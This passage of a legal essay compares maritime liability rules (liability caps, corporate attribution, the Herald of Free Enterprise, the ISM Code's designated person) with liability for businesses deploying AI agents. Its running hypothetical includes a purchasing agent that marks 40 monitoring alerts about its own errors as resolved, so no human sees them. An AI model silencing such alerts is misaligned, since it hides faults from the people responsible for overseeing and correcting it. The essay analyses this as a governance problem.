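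The earliest argument for the cap was that it would encourage investment. A British statute of 1734 limited shipowners' liability to prevent "any discouragement to merchants" who might put money into ships. Today the cap's defenders mostly argue that it keeps shipowners insurable. Carey argues that without a cap, an owner might find no insurer, or might pay premiums so high that the price of everything carried by sea would rise. Defenders add that victims are better off with a limited claim that somebody can pay than with an unlimited one against a bankrupt company.

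Nobody seems to defend the cap as fair to the victim. Lord Denning, an English judge, wrote in the 1960s that limiting liability "is not a matter of justice" and that convenience justified it.

The bulk carrier *Wakashio* ran onto a reef off Mauritius in July 2020 and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of its fuel. The oil funds did not apply because the ship was not a tanker carrying oil as cargo. It was insured for 46.5 million SDR, but Mauritius had accepted only the 1976 liability limits, which came to about 13 million SDR. In November 2021 the owners asked a court in Mauritius to cap the claims at $16.6 million, although the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List had predicted that the clean-up would cost hundreds of millions.

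The insurance argument cannot explain the lower figure, because the ship was already insured for more than three times as much. Defenders can point out that Mauritius could have adopted the higher limits, as Japan, the owner's home country, had, but the people who lived along the reef had no part in that choice.

The cap may also weaken deterrence. Once damage reaches the cap, the owner owes the same amount whether the total is $50 million or $500 million, and so has less reason to pay for precautions against the worst accidents. Owners also risk losing their ships, harming their reputations and paying higher premiums. These risks encourage care, but they have little to do with how much harm other people suffer.

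There is a good case for some cap, because an insurer has to know the most it might pay, but a much weaker case for any particular figure. Governments last agreed to raise the limits in 2012, by 51 per cent, and the new figures took effect in 2015. The oil funds also show that victims can receive more than the owner's capped payment if somebody else pays the rest.

### Ships without crews

The Comité Maritime International expects shipowners to remain vicariously liable when remote operators ashore navigate carelessly, since where a person works rarely determines vicarious liability. Carey (2026), in *Carriage of goods and maritime autonomous surface ships*, likewise thinks courts will probably treat remote operators as equivalent to crew when deciding whether a ship was fit to carry cargo.

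Liability is harder to assign when the satellite link fails or the navigation software makes a bad decision. The owner may have chosen the equipment carefully and the operator may have had no chance to intervene. The software's developers are normally too far from the ship's operation for the owner to be vicariously liable for them. A claimant could sue the developers directly, but would have to find the error in a complicated program, perhaps years after they wrote it.

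Software suppliers also fall outside the 1976 Convention, so their liability has no cap. Carey warns that claimants may pursue them to avoid the owner's limit. Firms that run remote operations centres may face the same risk, because an English appeal court has held that only someone who manages and controls a ship counts as its "operator" under the Convention. A faulty update could affect a whole fleet. Carey estimates that ten accidents on the scale of the *Wakashio* or the *Dali* could cost more than $40 billion.

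In her 2023 paper, Carey proposes that the owner of a ship that navigates itself should be strictly liable for it, and should get the cap on liability in return. She compares the ship to a dog, which cannot explain why it bit someone but whose owner should still pay. The shipowner could recover money from the software's supplier if their contract allowed it.

The Comité Maritime International takes no position, but regards strict liability as in some respects the clearest option. It also sets out objections. If a crewed ship and an autonomous ship behave identically, it seems unfair that only the autonomous ship's owner has to pay without fault. Owners might hide that a ship was navigating itself when it crashed. The rule could also start and stop applying during a voyage as control passed between people and the software.

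A milder option is to presume that the owner was at fault and let the owner prove otherwise. This helps a claimant who cannot inspect the software, but an owner who proves that an outside supplier was at fault would pay nothing. Another option is to treat a defective ship as itself at fault. The 1910 treaty on collisions already refers to the fault "of the vessel", and courts in some countries interpret that phrase to include hidden defects.

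### What would transfer to an AI agent

The simplest rule to borrow is that the deployer should pay for the harm an agent causes, rather than the named person. The deployer profits from the agent, decides what the agent may do and can include the cost of insurance in its prices. A night manager who might lose their house over one wrong approval would probably refuse the job, or refuse every request. As with tanker crews, the manager could remain personally liable for harm they caused intentionally, or recklessly and knowing it would probably result.

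In the purchasing-agent case, strict liability would spare the supplier from proving who at the four firms had been careless. The German retailer would pay and then try to recover part of the money from the others. But the logistics firm also deployed an agent, and its false report started the trouble. Under the Civil Liability Convention, when a spill involves two or more ships and nobody can reasonably separate the damage each caused, a claimant can recover the whole sum from any of the owners. Under a similar rule, the supplier could claim 4 million euros from either the retailer or the logistics firm, and those two would argue about their shares. A supplier who carelessly ignored an obvious mistake could receive less, as a negligent victim of an oil spill can.

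Full channelling would also stop the supplier from suing the integrator and the developer. That is a drawback when the deployer is a small business and the fault lies in a large developer's model. A tanker owner can have the ship surveyed, but a deployer cannot inspect a model's training. If only its customers could sue it, a developer might also use its contracts to exclude their claims. Strict liability for the deployer would therefore be safer if injured parties could still sue the developer, or if the deployer had a legal right to recover from the developer that no contract could remove.

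Compulsory insurance would transfer well from shipping to AI agents if somebody checked that each agent was insured, as ports do for tankers. Payment networks, online marketplaces and cloud companies could refuse access to any agent without a valid insurance certificate. As with tankers, the injured party should be able to claim directly from the insurer, since the deployer may have closed down by the time anyone discovers the loss.

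The law would need to define which kinds of harm the insurance covers. The tanker scheme deals with one substance and a fairly clear kind of damage, but even there the limits of coverage cause problems. The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* (2026) notes that the separate treaty on spills of ships' own fuel covers only oil, so it leaves out the newer fuels some ships now burn. Governments first adopted a treaty on other hazardous cargoes in 1996, and it should finally take effect in November 2027, according to LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary*. It will require insurance certificates for an estimated 65,000 ships. A first scheme for agents could cover only mistaken orders, cancellations and payments, where the loss is a sum of money that an accountant can check.

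A cap in return for strict liability could benefit both sides. Suppose the retailer had to pay without proof of fault, but only up to 3 million euros. The supplier could no longer recover all 4 million. But if it had less than a 75 per cent chance of proving fault, a certain 3 million would be worth more on average than a fault-based claim for 4 million, even before legal costs.

Setting the cap is harder for an agent than for a ship. Tonnage is a crude guide to the harm a ship can do, but it is public, and an owner cannot change it after an accident. The nearest equivalent for a purchasing agent might be the total value of orders it is allowed to place or cancel, which the deployer would register in advance. This would give deployers a useful incentive to limit the agent's power, because they could not get a lower cap otherwise. The measure would not suit an agent that manages a database,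 because one mistaken deletion could cause a loss far greater than the value of anything the agent is allowed to buy.

Many agents also share the same few models. If one faulty update made 10,000 purchasing agents cancel orders on the same morning, a cap of 3 million euros per agent would expose insurers to up to 30 billion euros. A single cap of 50 million euros for the whole event would leave an average of 5,000 euros per agent. Maritime law has a similar problem with fleets, because the 1976 Convention sets a limit for each "distinct occasion", and lawyers disagree about whether one software fault that wrecks several ships counts as one occasion or several. For AI agents, a shared fund above the individual caps would work better than either cap alone. The developers of the agents' underlying models could pay into it, much as oil companies pay into the oil spill compensation funds.

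An AI agent has no hull for a court to arrest and sell. A court could order a cloud company to switch the agent off, which would put some pressure on the deployer, but the deployer could start a copy elsewhere. Money can replace part of what arrest provides. Under the Civil Liability Convention, once an owner entitled to the liability cap has deposited the full amount with a court, or given an acceptable guarantee, other courts must release the ship if the claimants actually have access to that money. Insurance or a deposit could give an agent's victims the same security from the start. But it could not bring an unknown deployer to court, as arresting a ship often brings its owner, so the certificate would have to name the deployer and give an address where a claimant could deliver legal papers.

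## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A shipowner can be vicariously liable for an officer's mistake without being at fault itself, but its own conduct matters for other purposes. A shipowner loses the cap on its liability only through its own misconduct, and a court normally convicts someone of a serious crime only if that person had a guilty state of mind. If the retailer in the purchasing-agent case had a cap of 3 million euros on similar terms, the supplier could recover a fourth million only if the retailer itself was at fault.

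A company can know about a faulty boiler only through people, so courts need rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. English judges worked out many of these rules in cases about ships.

### The directing mind

The oldest leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Lennard's Carrying Company v Asiatic Petroleum Company* (1915). A ship carrying benzine ran aground after its poorly maintained engines failed, and fire destroyed the cargo. By statute, the owner was not liable for such a fire if it happened without the owner's "actual fault or privity", meaning that the owner was not to blame and did not know of the cause. The owner was a company that had left the ship to a management firm. John Lennard, a director of both, ran the ship in practice.

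The company argued that a manager's fault was not its own. Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, answered that a company has no mind or body, so a court must look for the person who is its "directing mind and will". *Lennard’s Carrying Company Limited v Asiatic Petroleum Company Limited*, a summary of the judgment, quotes him as saying that such a person's action is "the very action of the company itself". Lennard seemed to be that person. The company had to prove that he was not at fault, but he never testified, so it lost.

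A company's directing mind is harder to identify when the company has several layers of management. In 1961 the *Lady Gwendolen*, which carried stout for the brewer Guinness, was steaming fast up the Mersey in thick fog when it hit a ship at anchor. The master had barely looked at his radar. Guinness asked the court to cap its liability, arguing that navigation was the master's job, not the company's. According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the court put much of the blame on the marine superintendent, who had paid too little attention to how the master navigated in fog and had not told the owner about it. He could have learned from the ship's logs that the master habitually went too fast.

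The superintendent was probably too junior to be the directing mind of Guinness. But the managers above him, including a director responsible for the ships, had never treated radar in fog as their concern. Guinness lost its cap on liability because they had neglected a duty that Lloyd's Law Reports' *The Lady Gwendolen* (1965) summarises as impressing on the master how urgently he needed to use radar in fog.

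Polsteam, a Polish line with about a hundred ships, kept its cap on liability in a later case about radar and fog. The Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter reports that a captain on Polsteam's shore staff and his subordinates were at fault but were not the company's directing mind. The judge found no fault in the director-general, who had done what was reasonable for the owner of so large a fleet, including recognising the danger and impressing its urgency on the masters.

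In *The Marion* (1984), the House of Lords denied a shipowner its cap on liability even though a warning about the ship's charts had not reached the managing director of the firm that managed it. The tanker had dropped anchor off north-east England and damaged an oil pipeline that did not appear on the master's obsolete chart. The claims came to about $25 million, against a cap of less than £1 million. An inspector had earlier reported that the ship's charts were out of date, but his report reached only the managers' London office and not the managing director, who was often away. The judges regarded the missing system for checking charts as the managing director's own fault, and also criticised him for not arranging to hear of such reports. His fault counted as the owner's because he ran the firm to which the owner had entrusted the ship.

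Even so, many owners thought it safer not to know. ITIC, which insures ship managers, explains that senior managers used "actual fault or privity" to distance themselves from accidents, claiming they had left everything to a superintendent. The ISM Code's designated person ashore was meant to end this excuse.

### The general rule for companies

Criminal courts adopted the directing mind too, and in 1971 the House of Lords gave it a narrow meaning in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because an assistant had put out the wrong packets and the branch manager had not checked. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The judges decided that the branch manager counted as "another person". Tesco had hundreds of shops, and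 one judge thought it far from reasonable to treat every shop manager as the company.

The judges disagreed about who would have been senior enough. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, compares their tests. Lord Reid would have counted the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. Viscount Dilhorne required someone who controlled operations and took orders from nobody else in the company, which would exclude almost everyone. Lord Diplock looked to the company's constitution. The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected that the decision reduced a nationwide company to "a few men meeting, say, in London".

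The Privy Council loosened the rule in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian was a fund manager. Its chief investment officer and a colleague used clients' money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. They had authority to trade, but the board did not know about the purchase. New Zealand law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew they had it, and Meridian disclosed nothing. The Privy Council treated the investment officer's knowledge as Meridian's, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by leaving its board uninformed.

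Lord Hoffmann therefore asked whose knowledge was meant to count under this particular law. Since its purpose was rapid disclosure, he decided that the knowledge of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority counted, and Meridian was in breach. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), one of London's societies of barristers, explains that Hoffmann tied Haldane's phrase to the facts of *Lennard's*, so it was no longer the test for every case. His approach makes more sense than looking for a single directing mind in every company, but it is less predictable, because a firm may not find out whose knowledge counted until a court has interpreted the law in question.

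### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. It carried about 459 passengers and 80 crew. As it gathered speed outside the harbour, the sea poured onto the car deck, and within minutes the ferry capsized in shallow water. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193.

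The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was supposed to close the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin and missed the call to stations. The bosun, who had been working near the doors and was probably the last to leave the car deck, did not think that closing them was his job. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, had to make sure they were secure, but he was also due on the bridge before departure. He thought he saw Stanley coming and left. The master, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's standing orders, he was to assume the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

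Managers ashore had received warnings. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, heard that the company's ferries had gone to sea with doors open at least five times before. Managers knew about some of these sailings but did not tell the other masters. In 1985 one master asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. His memo went round the office, where several managers treated it as a joke. One asked in reply whether the ship needed an indicator to show that the storekeeper was awake and sober. The company fitted such lights to the *Herald*'s sister ships within days of the disaster.

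Sheen blamed Stanley, Sabel and Lewry, but he also found that the directors had never properly considered what orders they should give for the safety of their ships. He concluded that everyone in management shared the responsibility and that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

### Why the manslaughter case collapsed

In 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge, Mr Justice Turner, accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But after 27 days of trial he told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, including Lewry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, Sabel and Stanley.

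Under the directing-mind rule, the jury could convict P&O only if someone senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty of manslaughter. Turner found too little evidence against any such person. He also refused to let the prosecution combine several people's lesser faults into one serious enough for manslaughter, a method lawyers call aggregation.

The evidence that the risk was obvious was also weak. The prosecution had to show that the danger of sailing with the doors open would have been obvious to a reasonably prudent person in each defendant's position. P&O's own masters testified that the danger had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other lines described extra precautions on their ships but did not call P&O's system obviously dangerous. Turner said the danger was "not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them".

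The Law Commission therefore doubted that aggregation would have saved the prosecution. That seems right on the evidence the jury heard, but the masters' testimony is less reassuring than it sounds, because the danger might have occurred to more of them if managers had told them about the earlier sailings.

The Herald Families Association, which represented bereaved relatives, argued that a board could build "an impenetrable defence" by making none of its members responsible for safety, since no directing mind could then have failed in that duty. Small firms had no such protection, and the first English conviction of a company for manslaughter, in 1994, was of OLL Ltd, a one-man business whose managing director was plainly its directing mind.

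### Judging the company's own arrangements

Parliament had already tried another method for ships in the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which made it a crime for an owner to fail to take all reasonable steps to have its ship operated safely. A manager who had taken over this responsibility could be guilty too. An owner who had handed over that responsibility had a defence only if it had also taken reasonable steps to see that the manager did the job.

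The *Safe Carrier* case tested this law. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Ships*, a note in a maritime law journal, describes how the ship left port in September 1990 with a chief engineer who had joined it less than three hours earlier and needed at least three days to learn its machinery. The engines broke down three times in the next 24 hours, and a tug brought the ship back. The engineer had thought it was safe to sail, and no evidence showed who had decided to leave so soon.

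Prosecutors argued that the manager was guilty regardless of its own conduct. In 1994 the House of Lords disagreed, and Lord Keith doubted that Parliament meant to convict an owner because a steward forgot to close a porthole. The Act punished a company's own failure to take reasonable steps, such as having a rule to keep a ship in port until a new engineer was ready. The prosecution had not argued its case that way at trial, and it was too late to do so on appeal. Placing the duty on the company removes the need to find a guilty director, but someone must still prove which step the company failed to take.

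The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applied a similar idea to deaths. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care to the victim. The way senior management ran those activities must be a substantial element of the breach. No individual has to be guilty. The jury may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure.

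On the *Herald*'s facts, prosecutors could have used the mocking memos and the board's neglect without proving that any one manager had committed manslaughter. They would still have had to show conduct far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and the witnesses from other shipping lines would have made that difficult. It is unclear how far down senior management extends. Douglas's *Master or Servant* examines whether a ship's master is senior enough for the master's failings to count.

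The Act has not made large organisations easy to convict. *First case of corporate manslaughter against NHS trust collapses* (Dyer, 2016) reports that a judge stopped the first trial of a hospital trust halfway through because neither the trust nor one of its anaesthetists had a case to answer. In *R v. Cornish and Maidstone Tunbridge Wells Ruling 2016* (2016), the judge called the test for an individual's gross negligence "a very high hurdle".

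For other crimes, Parliament has widened the group of people whose offences count as the company's. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that since 26 December 2023 a company has been guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offence from 29 June 2026. The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manages them. Job titles do not matter. Good compliance procedures are no defence, and Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns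 that a company may be guilty even when it was the victim of its manager's crime.

Someone who runs a large region for Tesco might now qualify as a senior manager, though a branch manager probably would not. But the 2026 rule still requires one senior manager to have committed the whole offence, so it does not cover a case in which ten people each knew only some of the facts.

### What a deployer knows

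AI agents make such cases likely. Suppose warnings had been arriving at the German retailer for two weeks before its purchasing agent cancelled the orders. The Dutch integrator had told a junior IT employee by email that the agent sometimes recorded a full sailing as a failed delivery. A separate monitoring agent had found 40 such records and sent alerts to the purchasing agent, which marked every alert as resolved. The buying director knew the purchasing agent could cancel orders without approval, but had never heard about the errors.

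If English rules applied, the retailer would be treated under the *Tesco* test as knowing only what the director knew. The 2026 Act would not help a prosecutor either, because the director committed no offence and the IT employee is not a senior manager. But if a law required deployers to report a malfunction as soon as they knew of it, a court applying *Meridian* might well count the IT employee's knowledge as the retailer's, provided that dealing with the integrator's emails was part of the employee's job.

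The 40 alerts are a harder case because no human read them. Attribution rules depend on what a person knew, and an agent is not a person. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of the problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange argued that B2C2 must have known this was a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew from the time the program was written until the trades. This worked because the program followed fixed rules, but nobody at the integrator or the retailer wrote a rule telling the purchasing agent to close the alerts.

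In *The Lady Gwendolen*, the court blamed Guinness's management because somebody should have been checking how the master navigated. It did not treat the company as having read the ship's logs. This approach is better than declaring that a company knows everything its agents have recorded. That rule would give deployers a reason to record less, which would hurt investigators and victims. A retailer cannot read everything an agent writes in a night, but it can decide which alerts must reach a human and forbid the agent to close those alerts itself.

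### Three ways to close the gap

The retailer could name a person whose knowledge counts as its own. Contracts can already do this by treating notice to a particular person as notice to the company. The supplier and the integrator would know whom to warn, and the retailer could not later claim that the warning went to somebody too junior. But colleagues who want to protect the company might keep bad news from the named person, as managers did when they were content not to know. The rule should therefore also count whatever the named person would have learned if the retailer had passed on the alerts it was supposed to.

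A court could instead add up what all the employees knew, as American courts have sometimes done. In 1987 an appeal court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. On that view the retailer knew both that its agent could cancel orders alone and that the agent misread full sailings, even though no employee knew both. This approach prevents a firm from escaping liability by dividing up its work. But it also treats a large company as knowing combinations of facts that nobody there could realistically have put together, and it works badly for crimes that require intent, because combining what several innocent people knew does not establish a guilty intention. It also counts only what the company's own employees knew. If the integrator had never sent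 its email, adding up the knowledge of the retailer's staff would not have revealed the fault.

A duty to have a working system avoids the question of who knew. The supplier would ask whether the retailer had taken reasonable steps to get serious alerts to a human who could stop the agent, and on these facts it had not. This is the strongest of the three because it covers warnings that only software received and does not let the retailer benefit from ignorance.

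The shipping cases reveal two weaknesses in testing whether a company's internal arrangements were reasonable. First, what is reasonable depends partly on what other firms do, and the trial over the *Herald* shows that carelessness can look normal when the whole industry is careless. Deployers of AI agents have had little time to develop good habits, so a regulator would have to set some minimum requirements. Second, the supplier would struggle to prove what was missing from another company's arrangements, as the prosecutors of the *Safe Carrier*'s manager did. For compensation, the law could put the burden of proof on the deployer, as the old limitation rules put it on the shipowner, but a criminal court should be slower to do so.

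The duty works best when a named person receives the alerts. The retailer could test this by sending a false alert at two in the morning and timing how long a human took to answer. If nobody answered, the retailer would have to tell its directors, who could then hardly claim they did not know about the problem.

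## The designated person ashore

Every company subject to the ISM Code must appoint a designated person ashore, whose job is to make sure that directors hear about safety problems. This person commands no ship but can bypass the managers who run the ships. For a firm that uses AI agents in several departments, this role is the closest model in shipping.

### The clauses of the ISM Code

The *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* grew out of guidelines on the safe management of ferries that the IMO's Assembly called for in 1987, the year the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized. Clause 3.2 requires the company, as defined in clause 1.1.2, to write down the responsibility and authority of everyone whose work affects safety, and how these people relate to one another.

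Clause 4 requires the company to designate one or more people ashore with "direct access to the highest level of management". Their job includes monitoring the safety of each ship's operation and ensuring that the ship gets enough resources and support from the office. Clause 3.3 makes the company responsible for giving these people the means to do their job. Clause 5 leaves authority over safety with the master, who must also periodically review the safety management system and report its deficiencies ashore.

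Direct access matters most when a middle manager is the obstacle. Suppose a master reports three times that a fire pump is unreliable, and the superintendent, whose budget would pay for a new one, puts off the repair until the next dry dock. Without a designated person, the matter probably ends there, unless the master writes to a director he has never met. The designated person can take the reports to the managing director without permission from the superintendent or the superintendent's boss.

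The designated person has access to top management but no control over money. The managing director may listen and still refuse to buy a pump the ship needs, and the Code does not specify what the designated person should do next. Clause 4 therefore makes the designated person responsible for ensuring that a ship has adequate resources, which only other people can provide.

### What the role does not include

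*Designated persons*, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's guidance for operators of domestic vessels, describes the designated person's role as supporting the master. The designated person does not overrule the master. The guidance also calls it a common misconception that the designated person is simply an emergency contact. The same employee often does both jobs, but the designated person need not be reachable day and night. They must be able to act when the ordinary ways of raising a problem have failed, but not every complaint should go to them.

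In a very small Australian firm, the owner may also be the master and the designated person. That is sensible for a business with one boat, but the designated person's direct access to top management then serves no purpose, because they are the same person.

Being appointed as the designated person does not by itself make someone liable for the company's failures. ITIC, which insures ship managers, addresses their fear that "the buck stops" with the designated person. Anyone whose own negligence causes harm can face a claim, as was true before the ISM Code, but claimants usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money and insurance. ITIC does see one practical risk. After an accident, the managers of a Panamanian ship may be hard to identify, whereas the designated person's name is easy to find. ITIC also offers cover for designated persons, so its conclusion that few of them need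 separate cover goes against its own commercial interest.

A 2007 IMO circular recommends qualifications for the job and accepts three educational backgrounds: a relevant degree in management, engineering or physical science; a ship's officer's certificate with experience at sea; or other formal education with at least three years in a senior ship management job. The person should also know the Code, have taken part in at least one audit of a marine management system, and be able to present safety matters to top management and win its lasting support. That last ability may be the hardest to certify, but a designated person who lacks it will have little influence over the directors, even with access to them.

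### How British law turns the role into a duty

The Code mostly uses the word "should", and each state decides what happens to someone who ignores it. In the UK, *The Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2014* (UK Government, 2014) attached criminal penalties to the main duties. The government signed a replacement into law on 4 March 2026 (UK Parliament, *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026*, 2026). It took effect on 31 March and left the Code's own requirements unchanged (UK Government, *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations*, 2026).

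The table compares the 2014 rules with the UK Government's draft *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026*, which ministers sent to Parliament in January 2026.

| | 2014 regulations | January 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Owner that is not the ISM company | Subject to the Code's own rule on reporting who operates the ship | Must report the ISM company's name and details to the government, with no criminal penalty |
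| ISM company | Must hold valid certificates, follow the Code where EU rules applied it, and appoint a designated person with enough authority, resources, knowledge and experience | Must meet every requirement of the Code that applies to it and take all reasonable steps to have the ship operated under its safety management system |
| Master | Must operate the ship under its safety management system | The same |
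| Designated person | Monitors the ship's safe operation, takes the steps needed for compliance, and ensures proper provision for crew, equipment and maintenance | The same tasks, written as a direct duty |
| Penalty for the company | A fine | A fine |
| Maximum penalty for the master or designated person | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | The same |
| Defence | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence | All reasonable steps to avoid the offence |
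| Falsifying certificates | No separate offence | Up to six months in prison, a fine, or both |

The 2014 rules made it an offence if nobody carried out the designated person's tasks, but did not state who committed it. The draft regulations make the designated person responsible for that failure. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations* (2026) describes most of the offences as carried over from 2014. It calls a criminal penalty for breaching the owner's reporting duty disproportionate, because the ISM company has to identify itself anyway to get its certificates.

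The draft also drops the express duty that the company had in 2014 to give the designated person sufficient authority and to choose someone with enough experience of ships at sea and in port. It relies on the Code instead and turns each "should" into an obligation. That preserves the duty to provide resources, but the Code has no rule about the person's experience. The Code only requires companies to take IMO guidelines into account, which brings in the 2007 circular indirectly. The draft therefore makes it clearer whom to prosecute, but it is less explicit about the company's duties to that person.

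The British duty goes further than monitoring. A designated person must ensure "proper provision" for crew and maintenance, and can be imprisoned for failing to do so, even though the board controls the budget. The rule is tolerable because a designated person who took all reasonable steps has a defence. Someone who warned the directors in writing, explained the danger and pressed for a decision could argue that they had met that standard.

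The threat of prison has been mostly theoretical. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *PIR of the Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2014* (2021), the regulator's review of the law, reports that the agency had not needed to impose sanctions or take formal enforcement action against any company or vessel. Yet its inspectors recorded 1,884 deficiencies under the Code on British ships in 2018, and ships had to correct 397 of them before leaving port. The agency suggests that the cost of detention in port deters companies. That is plausible, but detention puts pressure on the company and does not test the designated person's own duty.

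### Why management finds it harder to plead ignorance

ITIC argues that the Code puts senior managers at greater legal risk than the designated person, because it weakens their old excuse that they did not know.

In *The Marion*, the inspector's report on the ship's obsolete charts reached the managers' London office and went no further. Today such a report should reach the designated person, and the result would be bad for the company whether or not that person passed it on. If they did, the managing director knew about the charts. If they didn't, the claimant could ask why the company had failed to use a channel meant for such warnings.

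How much an ignored warning from the designated person damages the company's case depends on the legal question. If a law asks whether the company took reasonable care, the warning is strong evidence that it did not. In death and injury claims under the US limitation act, a court might well treat the designated person's knowledge as the owner's, as courts do with a superintendent's. The warning would help a claimant much less under the 1976 Limitation Convention, because the claimant must show that the owner knew an accident would probably follow, not just that it knew about a fault.

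Few reported cases have depended on what a designated person knew, so most of this is inference from the older rules on attribution. English courts have looked more often at the safety system as a whole. In *The Eurasian Dream* (2002), a fire destroyed a car carrier and its cargo in Sharjah. The managers had supplied plenty of general documents, but the judge found the ship unseaworthy, partly because the master and crew knew too little about fires on car carriers and had no adequate manual written for that ship. The case shows that a court will examine what a crew could actually do as well as the company's paperwork, but it does not settle whether a designated person's knowledge counts as the company's.

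The personal duty in British law may help claimants here. A designated person who could go to prison has a strong reason to send the board written warnings, which become evidence of what the directors knew. A board that understands this may prefer a designated person who raises concerns informally, in conversation rather than in writing.

### The *El Faro*

The American cargo ship *El Faro* left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015. It sank near the Bahamas on 1 October in Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people on board died. Investigators later recovered its voyage recorder from the sea floor. The recorder held about 26 hours of data, including conversations on the bridge.

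On the ship's last night, two officers telephoned the master, Michael Davidson, in his cabin, worried about how close the ship would pass to the storm. The second mate proposed a route further south, but Davidson kept to his plan. Shortly before seven in the morning, with a cargo hold flooding and the engine stopped, he rang the company's designated person and reached his voicemail. Davidson left a message and called the company's emergency answering service, where an operator took down his details before connecting him. The two men spoke a few minutes after the first attempt, and Davidson reported the flooding, the ship's list and the loss of power. The designated person then contacted the Coast Guard, and the ship sank within the hour.

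By the time of the missed call, nobody ashore could have saved the ship. In its 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the sinking mainly to the master's failure to do enough to avoid the hurricane, his use of outdated weather information and his late decision to muster the crew. It also found that the company's poor oversight and inadequate safety management system had contributed. The NTSB regarded gaps in the crew's training for severe weather as signs of a weak safety culture.

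A designated person could have made more difference before the ship sailed, by asking whether the crew had the training and weather information they needed, and during the voyage, by checking how close the route came to the hurricane. Under the Code, the role includes this sort of monitoring. The Australian regulator warns companies against thinking of the designated person as a telephone number for emergencies. A company that does so can fill the post without anyone doing the monitoring.

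The owner asked a US court to cap its liability but settled with the families, so the court never had to decide whether the shore staff's knowledge counted as the owner's.

### Has the Code become paperwork?

The best recent evidence comes from the IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), which the IMO's secretariat commissioned from four outside experts. They interviewed 30 of the 51 people they invited from governments, shipping companies and other bodies. They also analysed 65 accident reports, 273 written answers from working seafarers, five years of audit results and eleven years of port inspections in the Asia-Pacific region.

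The study also reviews earlier research, much of which supports the complaint about paperwork. A 2003 book described excessive documents and irrelevant checklists. Bhattacharya compared two tanker companies and found that managers thought their safety systems were robust, while seafarers thought their own skill and experience kept them safe. Vandeskog spent time on eight ships over two and a half years and found that most participating seafarers disliked their ship's safety system. Several researchers found that crews were reluctant to report hazards because they expected to be blamed. This is a serious problem for a designated person, who can only pass on what people are willing to report.

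Other evidence favours the Code. Most participants in a Finnish study by Lappalainen and colleagues emphasised its benefits, especially better communication between ship and shore, though they also complained about bureaucracy. The world's fleet lost about 200 ships a year three decades ago and only 26 in 2023. But reported serious casualties rose by 6 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and better ships and navigation equipment could explain much of the fall in losses.

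The study cannot show how much the Code has improved safety. The experts chose accident reports that mentioned safety management, so the reports cannot show how often safety management fails across all accidents. The seafarers were asked which parts of the Code needed improvement, which invites criticism, and almost all of them were officers. The audit data came from several organisations in different formats, and the experts generally could not link records about the same ship. There was also no comparable group of ships outside the Code. The evidence shows that paperwork is a recurring problem, but it does not show that ships would be as safe without a designated person.

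The experts recommend changes to make the role more than a formality. They want the Code to make top management's responsibility clearer and let masters report breaches directly to the flag state or the port state. Where a manager operates the ship, they would require the owner to provide enough resources and name a contact for the manager's designated person. They also want the IMO to revisit its 2007 guidance and decide whether the designated person is "a role or a function". If it is only a function, several employees could share it, and a master with a problem might again not know whom to call.

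### A designated person for AI agents

Suppose the German retailer in the purchasing-agent case had appointed a designated person, and the Dutch integrator had sent its warning about misread sailings to that person instead of to a junior IT employee. The designated person checks the records, finds the 40 alerts that the agent closed, and asks the buying director to require human approval for cancellations. The director refuses because approvals would slow ordering.

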